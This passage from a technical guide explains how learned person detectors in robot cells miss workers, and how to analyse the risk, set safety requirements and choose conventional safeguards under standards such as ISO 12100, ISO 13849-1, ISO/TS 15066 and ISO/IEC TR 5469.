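Kurzidem and colleagues examined detector failures in the example cell and found three recurring patterns: hidden bodies, unusual poses and unexpected clothing. They do not report how many misses fit each pattern.

Workers were partly or completely hidden from a camera, for example by a box they were carrying. A detector trained on whole bodies relies on features such as the head, shoulders and legs, and from some angles a large box covers most of them. A carried box is also worse than a pillar, because someone who walks behind a pillar reappears after a step or two, while a box can hide the same side of the body until the worker reaches the robot arm. Kurzidem and colleagues rely on the three ceiling cameras to deal with this. Another option is software that looks for single joints or body parts, so that it can detect a person from the legs alone.

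The detectors also missed people in unusual poses, such as someone bending down to tie a shoe. Even when the whole body is in plain view, its outline is low and compact, unlike the upright figures in most training images. Kurzidem and colleagues added a conventional motion detector, which needs no training, to pick up movement that the learned detector misses. This helps with a person who is crawling or getting up, but less with someone who is barely moving while tying a shoe, and not at all with someone lying unconscious on the floor.

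Clothing can change a person's appearance just as much. A fire protection suit hides the face, the hair and much of the limbs' shape, and few image collections include such suits. Workers tend to wear them for rare jobs, so even months of filming in the plant might not capture one. The usual remedy is to deliberately add images of people in unusual clothing.

### Why the detector's own score is a poor alarm

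It would help if a detector's score dropped whenever the input was unlike its training images, but often it does not. Suppose a very simple network tells workers from vehicles only by how shiny they are. On some scale, the workers in the training images have a shininess of about 1 and the vehicles about 3. Training puts the boundary halfway, at 2, and might produce the formula

probability of "vehicle" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4(x − 2))),

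where x is the shininess. A typical worker gets a 2% probability of being a vehicle and a typical vehicle gets 98%, which is reasonable. Then a worker comes in wearing an aluminium-coated heat suit with a shininess of 5. The training images contained nothing like it, yet the formula gives a 99.999% probability that this is a vehicle.

The score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between the two labels. This distance is a fair measure of certainty for familiar inputs. But an input can also be far from the boundary because it is far from everything in the training data, and the formula scores both cases the same way. Real networks combine many features, but their last step is often similar.

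Some detectors score each label separately, so an unfamiliar worker may score low on both labels. This is no safer, because the software then treats the worker as background.

Thumm and colleagues measured a related kind of overconfidence. Their network also estimates its own error, and they used that estimate to calculate a sphere around each predicted joint position that should miss the real joint in only 0.01% of cases. On test recordings, the spheres missed it in 0.68% of cases. When they replayed failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm, the spheres led to 24,722 contacts that the software had approved as safe.

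They then resized the spheres according to the errors on a separate set of recordings. This reduced the failures to 0.016% and the contacts to four. The correction is valid only if new situations resemble those recordings. Thumm and colleagues warn that in unfamiliar situations the real error tends to grow faster than the network's estimate of it, so their system separately checks for unfamiliar input while it runs.

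### The death at a South Korean packing plant

On 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man at a plant in Goseong, South Korea, that packs bell peppers and other vegetables. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether it was working. The robot's arms seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

Police said that a robotic arm that crushed a man to death in a South Korean vegetable packing factory had not mistaken him for a box, contrary to local reports cited in Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023). In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station says that the machine just moved boxes onto pallets and was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. A second police official,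 who did not give a name, said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". According to this official, security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the machine.

Nobody has established that a learned component was involved, and the police statements are evidence against it. They date from the first days of the investigation, when the evidence pointed to human error more than to a problem with the machine, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

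If the official was right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the machine was dangerous because it reacted to boxes whether or not a person was holding one. This would be a functional insufficiency that involved no machine learning, so better training data could not have prevented it. Sensing people separately, or keeping them out of reach while the arms could move, might have prevented it.

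### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Better evidence of misreading comes from cars. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that tests cars, drove three 2023 models at 40 kilometres per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

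The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much speed each car lost before it reached the dummy. With low beams, the Honda and the Mazda had these results:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
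| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the strips, even in light in which it slowed for plain black clothes. Moving strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have caused the braking systems to detect the body as separate pieces, but they leave the cause open. The sensors may have been inadequate, or the detection software may have handled variation badly.

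The Honda had done well in IIHS's regular night-time test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Honda called the new testing "non-standard" in a reply quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems cant see people* (2025). That description is accurate, but people on real roads do not dress like the standard dummy. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly.

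The strips in this test were on black clothes, but road workers wear them on bright orange or yellow. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring association, used real high-visibility workwear to test four newer cars, with five runs per condition. In daylight, the workwear did not make the cars perform worse. At night, a Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time in either outfit, while a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 did better with the workwear. A Honda Accord reacted in three of five runs with ordinary clothes and in none with the workwear. If clothing made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance of all three reactions falling in the runs with ordinary clothes. The Accord result is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the CR-V's failures make it harder to dismiss.

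Detectors in factories are likely to fail in the same way, but not at the same rates. Many factory workers wear reflective strips, and a detector trained on people in ordinary clothes may handle these badly. Reflective strips send light back towards its source, and a car's headlights are fairly close to its camera. A ceiling camera in a hall with ordinary lamps gets much less of this reflection, but a depth camera with its own infrared projector next to the lens could get a lot. A robot arm can also stop more safely than a car when a shape is doubtful. Braking hard for nothing can cause a crash on a road, but stopping an arm usually only delays production.

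### How the two hazards relate

Unrepresentative data is one cause of misreading, but either hazard can occur without the other. The hypothetical welding robot that learned its risks from workers in goggles could interpret the scene correctly and still start too early. A detector trained on ideal data will still miss a worker if a stack of pallets hides them from every camera.

A signal can also be present but ambiguous. Suppose a certain blurred shape is a worker in 30% of cases and a vehicle in 70%. A detector trained on representative data would learn these probabilities, but if it reported only the more likely label, it would label every one of those workers a vehicle. More images of the same quality would not help, because the shapes look identical. The plant needs a sharper sensor or an arm that stops at a 30% chance of a person.

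An investigator can often find out which problem caused an accident. Suppose the arm in the example cell has struck a worker who was carrying a box. The investigator first checks whether the information was in the sensor signal, by showing the raw images from all three cameras to people who do not know what happened. If nobody can find the worker, and the depth data show nothing either, more training images are unlikely to help, and the plant should change the cameras, the lighting or the layout. If everyone sees two legs under the box, the signal was good enough. (This works only if the plant has kept the raw recordings and not just the detector's labels.)

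The investigator then counts how many training images show workers with boxes of that size, from that angle and in that light. If there are none, this suggests a cause but is little proof, because detectors can also recognize many things that were not in their training data. The investigator therefore adds such images, retrains the detector and tests it on new recordings with different workers and boxes. If it now detects these workers, the gap in the data was probably the cause. The investigator should also repeat the old tests, since retraining can make the detector worse in other situations.

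If the misses remain, the fault may lie in the labels, the image resolution or the network. Munasinghe and colleagues' two networks show that the network can matter, since they had the same sensor signal and training data but their results on people differed by 12 percentage points. The result can also be mixed. More varied training helped the simulated arms cope with a moved camera but barely helped them with a new starting pose.

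For the cars, even the first check is unresolved. The Subaru's success shows that a car's sensors can pick up enough information to detect a dummy with reflective strips, but it doesn't show that the Honda's or the Mazda's sensors did. Kidd and Spivey measured only how the cars braked, so finding out whether the sensors or the software was at fault would require the raw recordings from the cars that failed.

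## Assessing the risk and setting a safety requirement for the learned part

How well the detector in the example cell has to work depends on what could happen if it misses a worker and how often workers come near the arm. Under ISO 12100, the assessor first assumes the machine has no protective measures, which here means an unguarded arm with people around it. The assessor describes how people will use the cell, lists who could get hurt and how, estimates each risk and decides which risks need a protective measure.

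This order also works for a cell with a learned component, but the standards give little detailed guidance. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes the ISO 12100 procedures as quite generic, and Adigun and colleagues found that the robot standards of the time did not explain how to deal with machine learning. For a learned detector, the assessor also has to search for triggering conditions.

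### How people will use the cell, and misuse it

The assessor first sets the machine's limits, which IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, divides into space, time and use. The use limits cover every operating mode and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, including attempts to defeat the safeguards.

In the example cell, the arm stops for people but not for vehicles. Workers in a hurry may notice that production keeps running if they walk close behind a vehicle or ride on one. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers now have to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function. The cell's designers could move the walkway further from the arm, so that people passing by do not stop it.

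The next task is to list everyone who could get hurt. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) recommends including even people who seem unlikely to be hurt at this stage. IFA also asks assessors to cover the machine's whole life, including setting up, teaching, clearing faults, cleaning and maintenance.

An assessment that covers only normal production would miss some of the hardest situations for the detector. A cleaner may come at night with half the lights off, push a trolley the size of a vehicle and kneel to reach under the arm. A technician may already be within the arm's reach when the power comes back on. Gleirscher and colleagues note that trapping accidents can happen during programming, maintenance and teaching, and the man who died in Goseong had come to check the machine.

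The people who do these jobs should help write the list. An engineer might write that workers carry tool boxes, without knowing that the late shift carries cartons stacked to eye level because the only trolley is broken. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that such analyses rely heavily on expert opinion and are only as good as the analyst.

### Searching for hazards that no broken part causes

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every component, asks how it could fail and traces the consequences. For the example cell, this identifies a dark camera, a frozen computer and a stuck relay. The cell needs this analysis because cameras break. But it would miss the case of the worker with the box, because every part is working. The analyst could add a row for "detector misses a person", but FMEA would not help determine when that happens.

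Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from unsafe actions and treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly, for example because of bad timing. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how the analyst defines accidents and hazards, draws the control loops, identifies unsafe commands, looks for their causes and derives requirements.

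The hazard in the example cell is that the arm moves while a worker is closer than the protective separation distance. This meets the criteria of Leveson and Thomas, which *RL-STPA* (2026) repeats: a hazard is a state of the whole system that should never occur and that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The detector missing a worker is not a hazard by these criteria because it is only one component's contribution, and neither is the arm moving, because the arm has to move to do its job.

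STPA then asks about four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the stop command, they are:

- The controller does not give the command, although a worker is too close.
- The controller gives the command when stopping does harm, for example while the arm is pressing someone's hand against a fixture.
- The command comes too late, because the software waits for several images to agree.
- The stop ends too soon. A worker kneels behind the arm's base, the detector reports an empty floor and the arm starts again.

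An analyst who thinks only about missed detections would probably overlook the trapped hand.

The car industry's standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448, starts from triggering conditions, which are often combinations of circumstances. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car radar with a narrow field of view, which detects a slow car in time on a straight road but too late in a bend. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and everything that helped to hide it. The full condition here is therefore a worker carrying a large box towards the arm at an angle that hides most of the body from all three cameras, not just the large box.

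The analyst can find triggering conditions by collecting candidates from standards, accident reports and workers, then testing the function with and without each one. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes this procedure for simulated driving, including a search for the threshold at which a condition starts to matter. It also states that the real world contains infinitely many triggering conditions, too many to cover by hand.

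Search software like that of Adigun and colleagues can do part of this work. They suggest, for example, varying the light level between 100 and 10,000 lux. But the software searches only the ranges someone has entered. If cleaners work by emergency lighting, at far less than 100 lux, the search will not cover those conditions.

STPA and SOTIF work well together. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) used STPA to identify the triggering conditions of SOTIF hazards. FMEA is harder to extend to these hazards. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) rated methods for centres that control ships from shore, and found that STPA had covered SOTIF hazards but nobody had yet applied FMEA to them. The rating was preliminary and based on expert judgement, not on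 a trial of the methods.

For a learned component, the search must also cover how people built it. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning systems, and only two modelled development as well as operation. Their version of STPA adds data preparation, training and evaluation to the control loops. In the example cell, the decision to stop filming therefore also counts as a command, and it is unsafe if nobody has filmed the night shift.

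The table works through one hazard, using STPA for the first three rows and SOTIF for the next two.

| Step | Entry for the example cell |
|---|---|
| Loss | A worker suffers an injury |
| Hazard | The arm moves while a worker is closer than the protective separation distance |
| Unsafe command | The controller does not order a stop |
| Triggering condition | A worker approaches with a box that hides the head and chest from all three cameras |
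| Functional insufficiency | The detector performs badly on half-hidden bodies |
| Cause in development | The filming plan had no entry for carried boxes |
| Possible responses | Slow the arm down; add a camera at knee height; film workers with boxes and retrain; ban large boxes near the arm |

The ban is the cheapest response, but as an instruction it comes last in the ISO 12100 order.

### Writing the operational design domain

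For each triggering condition, someone has to decide whether the robot must handle it or the plant must keep it away from the robot. These decisions go into the operational design domain (ODD), a written description of the conditions in which the robot should work safely.

Kurzidem and colleagues point out that industrial automation has no standard ODD, so they borrowed the structure of PAS 1883, a British specification for automated driving. Their ODD has three parts. The environment includes dust, light and temperature. The dynamic elements are people, vehicles and the things people carry. The scenery is the layout of the hall, including its background and anything that could hide a person or cast a shadow.

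One of their entries limits walking speed to 1,600 mm/s, the speed of arms and legs to 2,000 mm/s and acceleration to 2,000 mm/s². These limits affect the protective separation distance, because someone running at 3,000 mm/s covers nearly twice as much ground before the robot arm stops as someone walking at the limit. The entry should specify whether the limb speed includes walking. If the limb speed excludes it, a walking worker's hand could approach at 3,600 mm/s.

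Every limit is an assumption about a particular workplace, so someone who works there has to confirm it. In the table below, the two speeds come from Kurzidem and colleagues. The other limits are invented, and the last column is a suggestion.

| Part of the ODD | Limit | Who should confirm it on site |
|---|---|---|
| Moving elements | Walking speed up to 1,600 mm/s | The safety officer, by timing people on every shift |
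| Moving elements | Limb speed up to 2,000 mm/s | The safety officer, with the workers who reach into the cell |
| Moving elements | Carried boxes up to 60 cm wide | The logistics manager, who also reports new packaging |
| Environment | 300 to 1,000 lux at floor level | The building technician, with a light meter, at night and in low sun |
| Scenery | Nothing taller than 1 metre within 4 metres of the arm | The shift supervisor, at the start of each shift |

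An ODD needs to describe how often each input occurs as well as set limits. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper on aircraft systems, treats a careful description of these frequencies as a key part of defining the ODD. For example, the entry "workers may crouch" fits both a maintenance cell, where people crouch often, and a hall where they rarely do.

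Copying the ODD from the test hall defeats its purpose. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving, separates the ODD, in which a vehicle can operate, from the target operational domain, in which it will operate. An ODD from the test hall may correctly describe what the detector can do, but it doesn't describe the plant. For example, Kurzidem and colleagues assume that other measures deal with vibration, and someone would have to check that assumption in a hall with an overhead crane.

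The plant should therefore write its own description of the operating conditions, based on visits during every shift, and compare it line by line with the manufacturer's ODD. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for driving systems, in which the manufacturer supplies the ODD and the operator must stay within it. It also warns against vague boundaries. A limit such as "at least 300 lux" is better than "adequate lighting" because a technician can check it.

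### From injuries to a performance level

The assessor now estimates how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 13849-1 combines the answers in a risk graph, which gives the required performance level:

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally heals | Rare and short | a | b |
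| Normally heals | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Permanent or fatal | Rare and short | c | d |
| Permanent or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

IFA explains that exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and it counts as long if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. It makes no difference whether one person or several people are exposed.

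DGUV lists five factors for avoidance in the 2023 edition of the standard. Avoidance is scarcely possible if the danger arises too fast, if there is no room to escape, or if people cannot perceive it. The other two factors, unskilled users and complicated operation, count only in combination with other unfavourable factors.

A learned detector makes danger harder to notice. The arm looks the same whether or not the detector has found the worker, and someone who has seen the arm stop many times will expect it to stop again.

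A fast, powerful arm in a busy hall would need PL e, or PL d if it moved slowly enough for people to step aside. Kurzidem and colleagues chose PL b, which in the risk graph applies only to injuries that normally heal, but they do not publish the ratings behind that choice. An assessor may go down one level, for example from c to b, if a hazardous event is unlikely, but must justify and document the reduction. IFA also lets the assessor count the risk reduction from measures that work independently of the control system, such as a mechanical guard.

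A plant with a stronger arm or fewer guards therefore cannot simply adopt PL b. The risk graph does not apply where a product standard already sets the level. Robot safety functions have traditionally needed PL d, so the assessor should check for such a standard first.

### From "improbable collision" to a limit on missed people

Kurzidem and colleagues start from this requirement for the whole system: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." It becomes a requirement for the detector in four steps:

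1. The arm can only hit someone while it is moving, so it must stop whenever a person is closer than the protective separation distance.
2. The controller can only order this stop if the detector reports the person in time.
3. A missed person can lead to a collision, while a false alarm only interrupts work. The detector therefore needs a "sufficiently low" missed-detection rate within the ODD.
4. "Sufficiently low" means PL b, or fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

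According to DGUV's list, a full specification also includes the event that triggers the safety function, the required reaction, the permitted response time, how often the function has to act and the conditions for a restart. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car that brakes for pedestrians, also limits the error in a pedestrian's position to 50 centimetres.

The fourth step has no agreed method. A missed-detection rate is the share of people the detector misses, while PL b is a number of failures per hour, so deriving a limit on one from the other requires stating how often people approach. Kurzidem and colleagues call the step from system requirements to model requirements "non-trivial" and consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for a model. The safety case for the braking car allows the detector to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and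 cites an earlier paper as the inspiration for this requirement. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose a formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety sensors. If L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of times per hour that the function has to act, the probability of a correct response must be greater than

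1 − L/D.

PL b allows the detector to miss at most 1 in 100,000 approaches if there is one approach an hour, and at most 1 in 3 million if there are 30. Morikawa and Matsubara add that the specification was not widely used and that each industry still had to discuss whether it suits machine learning.

The formula also works poorly when exposure is rare. Accepting a lower PL where people seldom come makes sense for a relay, which can fail while nobody is near, but a detector can only miss someone who is there. Suppose injuries would heal, people can scarcely avoid the hazard, and approaches fall from 30 an hour to one. The required level drops from c to b, and the limit on misses rises from 1 in 10 million approaches to 1 in 100,000. The requirement would then allow about three times as many missed people per hour, although far fewer people come near the arm.

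Even with a limit per approach, the developers still need a limit per image. Suppose there are 30 approaches an hour and the cameras deliver 12 images of each person before the arm has to start braking. PL b then permits very different miss rates, depending on how the software uses the images and whether misses occur together:

| Assumption | Permitted misses per image |
|---|---|
| Every missed image counts as a dangerous failure | 1 in 36 million |
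| One detection stops the arm, but the detector misses a given person in all 12 images or in none | 1 in 3 million |
| Six detections stop the arm, and misses are independent | 4.7% |
| One detection stops the arm, and misses are independent | 29% |

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) takes the strictest view for cars, and rejects a classifier that fails once in 100 million images if the car may fail only once in a billion. A detector that misses a quarter of the people, as the example cell's did in its difficult test, would still satisfy the last row.

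Pai used the rule of six detections in 12 for a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs at airports. The system may overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, and from this Pai derived a limit of 10% missed images. Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent, but argues that treating them as independent is acceptable for setting the requirement, though not for proving that the system meets it.

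This argument is only partly convincing. A detector that missed the same tenth of signs in every image, and always found the rest, would meet the 10% limit but overlook 500 times as many signs as allowed. Pai's method would catch this only because it also requires testing the overall limit with realistic image sequences.

For the example cell, the requirement is therefore probably best stated as a limit per approach, because such a limit does not depend on how misses are distributed over the images. It could read: "Within the ODD, and with at most 30 approaches an hour, the arm fails to stop in time in no more than 1 in 3 million approaches." Developers can still use a limit per image as a working target.

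If no available measure can meet a requirement, Kurzidem and colleagues would renegotiate it in light of the use case. This is reasonable if the use also changes, for example to a slower arm or fewer people nearby. Relaxing the requirement without such a change means the plant accepts a higher risk of injury.

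## Deciding what the learned part may control

The limit of one failed stop in 3 million approaches applies to the detector in the example cell only if nothing else protects the worker. The engineer decides whether that is so, by choosing how much of the safety function to give the learned component. This choice usually affects the risk more than any later work on data or testing. There are three options:

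- The learned component does the robot's task, and conventional safety functions limit what the arm can do. For example, a trained model chooses the movements while a laser scanner stops the arm when anything comes too close.
- The learned component shares a safety function with a conventional channel, and either of them can stop the arm.
- The learned component carries the safety function alone, so a worker it misses has no other protection. This can also mean that an outside body has to assess the machine.

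### Usage levels and technology classes

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged. It grades each use of AI by its influence on safety. The examples in the last column are suggestions for the robot cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | The learned detector decides whether the arm stops |
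| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | Learned software checks the cameras for dirt |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Learned software helps to write the stop program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Learned software helps to write a diagnostic display |
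| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner swings the arm towards a walkway, so the scanner has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | Learned software reads part numbers on a separate computer |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One component may contain technology from several classes. The program libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

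According to the report, no adequate methods are known for Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, existing safety standards suffice for any class. The same network may therefore be unacceptable for stopping the arm but acceptable for choosing its movements, provided that a conventional safety system keeps those movements safe. Only level D allows the component to keep learning in use, so a detector that stops the arm cannot continue training once it is in service.

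A learned component is at level D or C if conventional functions limit it, and at A1 if it performs the safety function alone. If it shares the function with a conventional channel, its level depends on that channel. Under TR 5469, AI is at level C if it clearly adds to safety and its failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The engineer can check this by asking whether the conventional channel alone would meet the required performance level. If it would, the learned detector is at level C. Otherwise the detector is at A1, even with the conventional channel in place.

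### Conventional limits

A fence works the same way whether an engineer or a neural network chose the robot's movements. But it takes up floor space and prevents people from working with the robot, so many plants use sensors instead.

A light curtain must stand far enough from the arm that the arm stops before someone who has broken a beam can reach it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the formula from ISO 13855:

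S = K × T + C.

K is the approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand. T is the total time until the machine has stopped. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before a beam detects it, and equals 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. For a walking person, with T = 0.5 seconds and d = 30 mm, the curtain has to be 1,600 × 0.5 + 8 × 16 = 928 mm away.

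A safety-rated laser scanner measures distances in a horizontal plane just above the floor. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, the arm slows when someone enters an outer warning field and stops when they reach an inner protective field. The paper also uses recordings of where people walk to propose new settings for these fields. If learned software tracks the people, that is a level B use, because the software runs before the scanner goes into service. Bad data can still cause harm; for example, recordings from a quiet fortnight might show nobody using a corner where cleaners kneel every Friday.

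The scanner covers only one plane, so it can miss a person who is not standing upright, according to Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*. Some newer safety sensors monitor a volume. Sonair's ultrasonic sensor meets PL d, according to Control Design's *Acoustic and capacitive 3D sensors make their presence felt at Automate*, and Sick's depth camera is certified to PL c, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*. Such sensors could detect people below the scanner's plane, but they would also stop the arm for vehicles.

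The robot's own safety controller can also cap the arm's speed, keep the arm inside a permitted space, or hold it in a monitored standstill. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists "monitored standstill" and "software limit" among the terms that ISO 10218-1 newly defined in 2025.

Standing still is usually a good safe state for a fixed arm. A two-legged humanoid has no safe state that simple, because it falls over when it loses power. It can also walk towards the light curtain, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* adds the robot's approach speed to the person's.

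The controller can also allow contact and limit how hard it is. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns a force limit into a speed limit:

v = (F ÷ √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h),

where F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, m_r the moving mass of the robot and m_h the mass of the body part. Suppose F is 140 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the body part counts as 40 kg. An arm with 20 kg of moving mass may then travel at 0.24 metres per second, and one with 5 kg at 0.42. That is slow for production, and the formula says nothing about sharp edges.

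Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a test of such limits around a learned planner, carried out for the Hitachi group. A simulated arm had learned by trial and error to carry a workpiece while a worker entered its space in various ways. The researchers added protective and monitoring measures around the planner and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and using all of them together raised it further. The measures also interrupted some runs that the planner would have completed safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost output acceptable, but the worker was simulated, and real workers may behave less predictably.

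### The protective separation distance

A robot that slows and stops according to how close people are uses speed and separation monitoring. Its central quantity is the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the specification ISO/TS 15066, part of which has since moved into ISO 10218-2:

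S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr.

In one example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that moves at 1.0 metre per second. The system needs 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.80 m |
| Sr | Distance the arm covers while the system reacts | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
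| Ss | Distance the arm covers while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.47 m |

More than half of the total distance comes from the person's walking. Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because both the person and the arm keep moving. Waiting for five matching images takes a detector 0.16 seconds, which raises the distance from 1.47 to 1.89 metres. A team that makes its detector steadier in this way therefore needs more floor space or a slower arm.

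The formula also works in reverse. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* solves it for the highest speed at which the arm may approach a person at a given distance. With the same reaction time, braking and allowances, the results are:

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 1.47 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.48 m/s |
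| 0.64 m | 0 |

All the inputs must be worst-case values. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that this includes computing times, so a median is not good enough.

The worst case can also get worse after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. For nearly the same example, but with weaker brakes that need 0.5 seconds, it calculates 1.90 metres. Under the degraded conditions in the paper's example, a robot at a measured distance of 2.0 metres is about 0.86 metres too close, even though it would seem to have a little room to spare.

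### What these limits leave uncovered

Limits on distance, speed and force are based on the assumption that harm comes from the robot's body, including whatever is attached to it. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and the parts it holds when calculating the space that a robot may sweep through while stopping. This covers a long pipe sticking out of the gripper, but not objects that leave the robot.

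A dropped load is the most ordinary case. Suppose a learned gripping program has picked up a heavy casting badly. The arm stops as it should when a worker approaches, but the worker steps closer and the casting slips out onto their foot. The monitored stop checks that the joints are still, but it doesn't check the grip. A gripper that stays closed without power would help, as would a conventional check of the gripping force before the arm lifts anything.

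A welding arc can damage eyes well outside the protective separation distance, even if the robot's arm barely moves. In the hypothetical case of the robot that starts to weld before people have put on their goggles, no limit on speed or position would have protected their eyes. That hazard calls for a screen around the weld and an interlock that cuts the welding current when someone opens the screen.

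An arm holding a tool such as a nail gun, laser or spray nozzle can endanger a bystander even when it is still and at the correct distance, because the tool may be pointing at them. A safety-rated limit on the tool's direction can prevent this, as can a switch that enables the trigger only when the tool is pressed against the workpiece.

A robot's load can itself be a hazard. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 incident in which a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers were treated on site and 24 went to hospital. According to the article, the robot worked as designed, but the safety system had never taken its load into account.

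An assessor can look for such cases by listing everything the learned component can command, including the gripper, the welding current and the trigger. For each command, the assessor asks what would prevent an injury if it came at the worst possible moment. If the only safeguard is that the learned component would not give the command then, the component is performing a safety function and belongs at level A1, even if the drawings show it as part of the ordinary controls.

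### When a second channel is independent

A second channel improves safety only by catching people the learned detector misses. Suppose the detector misses a worker in 1 of every 1,000 approaches. To reach the limit of 1 in 3 million, the second channel may miss at most 1 in 3,000 of the workers the detector missed.

Multiplying the miss rates of separate channels can understate how often they fail together, because they may miss the same people. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 people, and a second channel misses 1 in 3,000 overall but a tenth of those the detector misses. Both then fail together in 1 in 10,000 approaches. Multiplying their separate rates would give 1 in 3 million, so the second channel would seem good enough even though joint failures happen 300 times too often.

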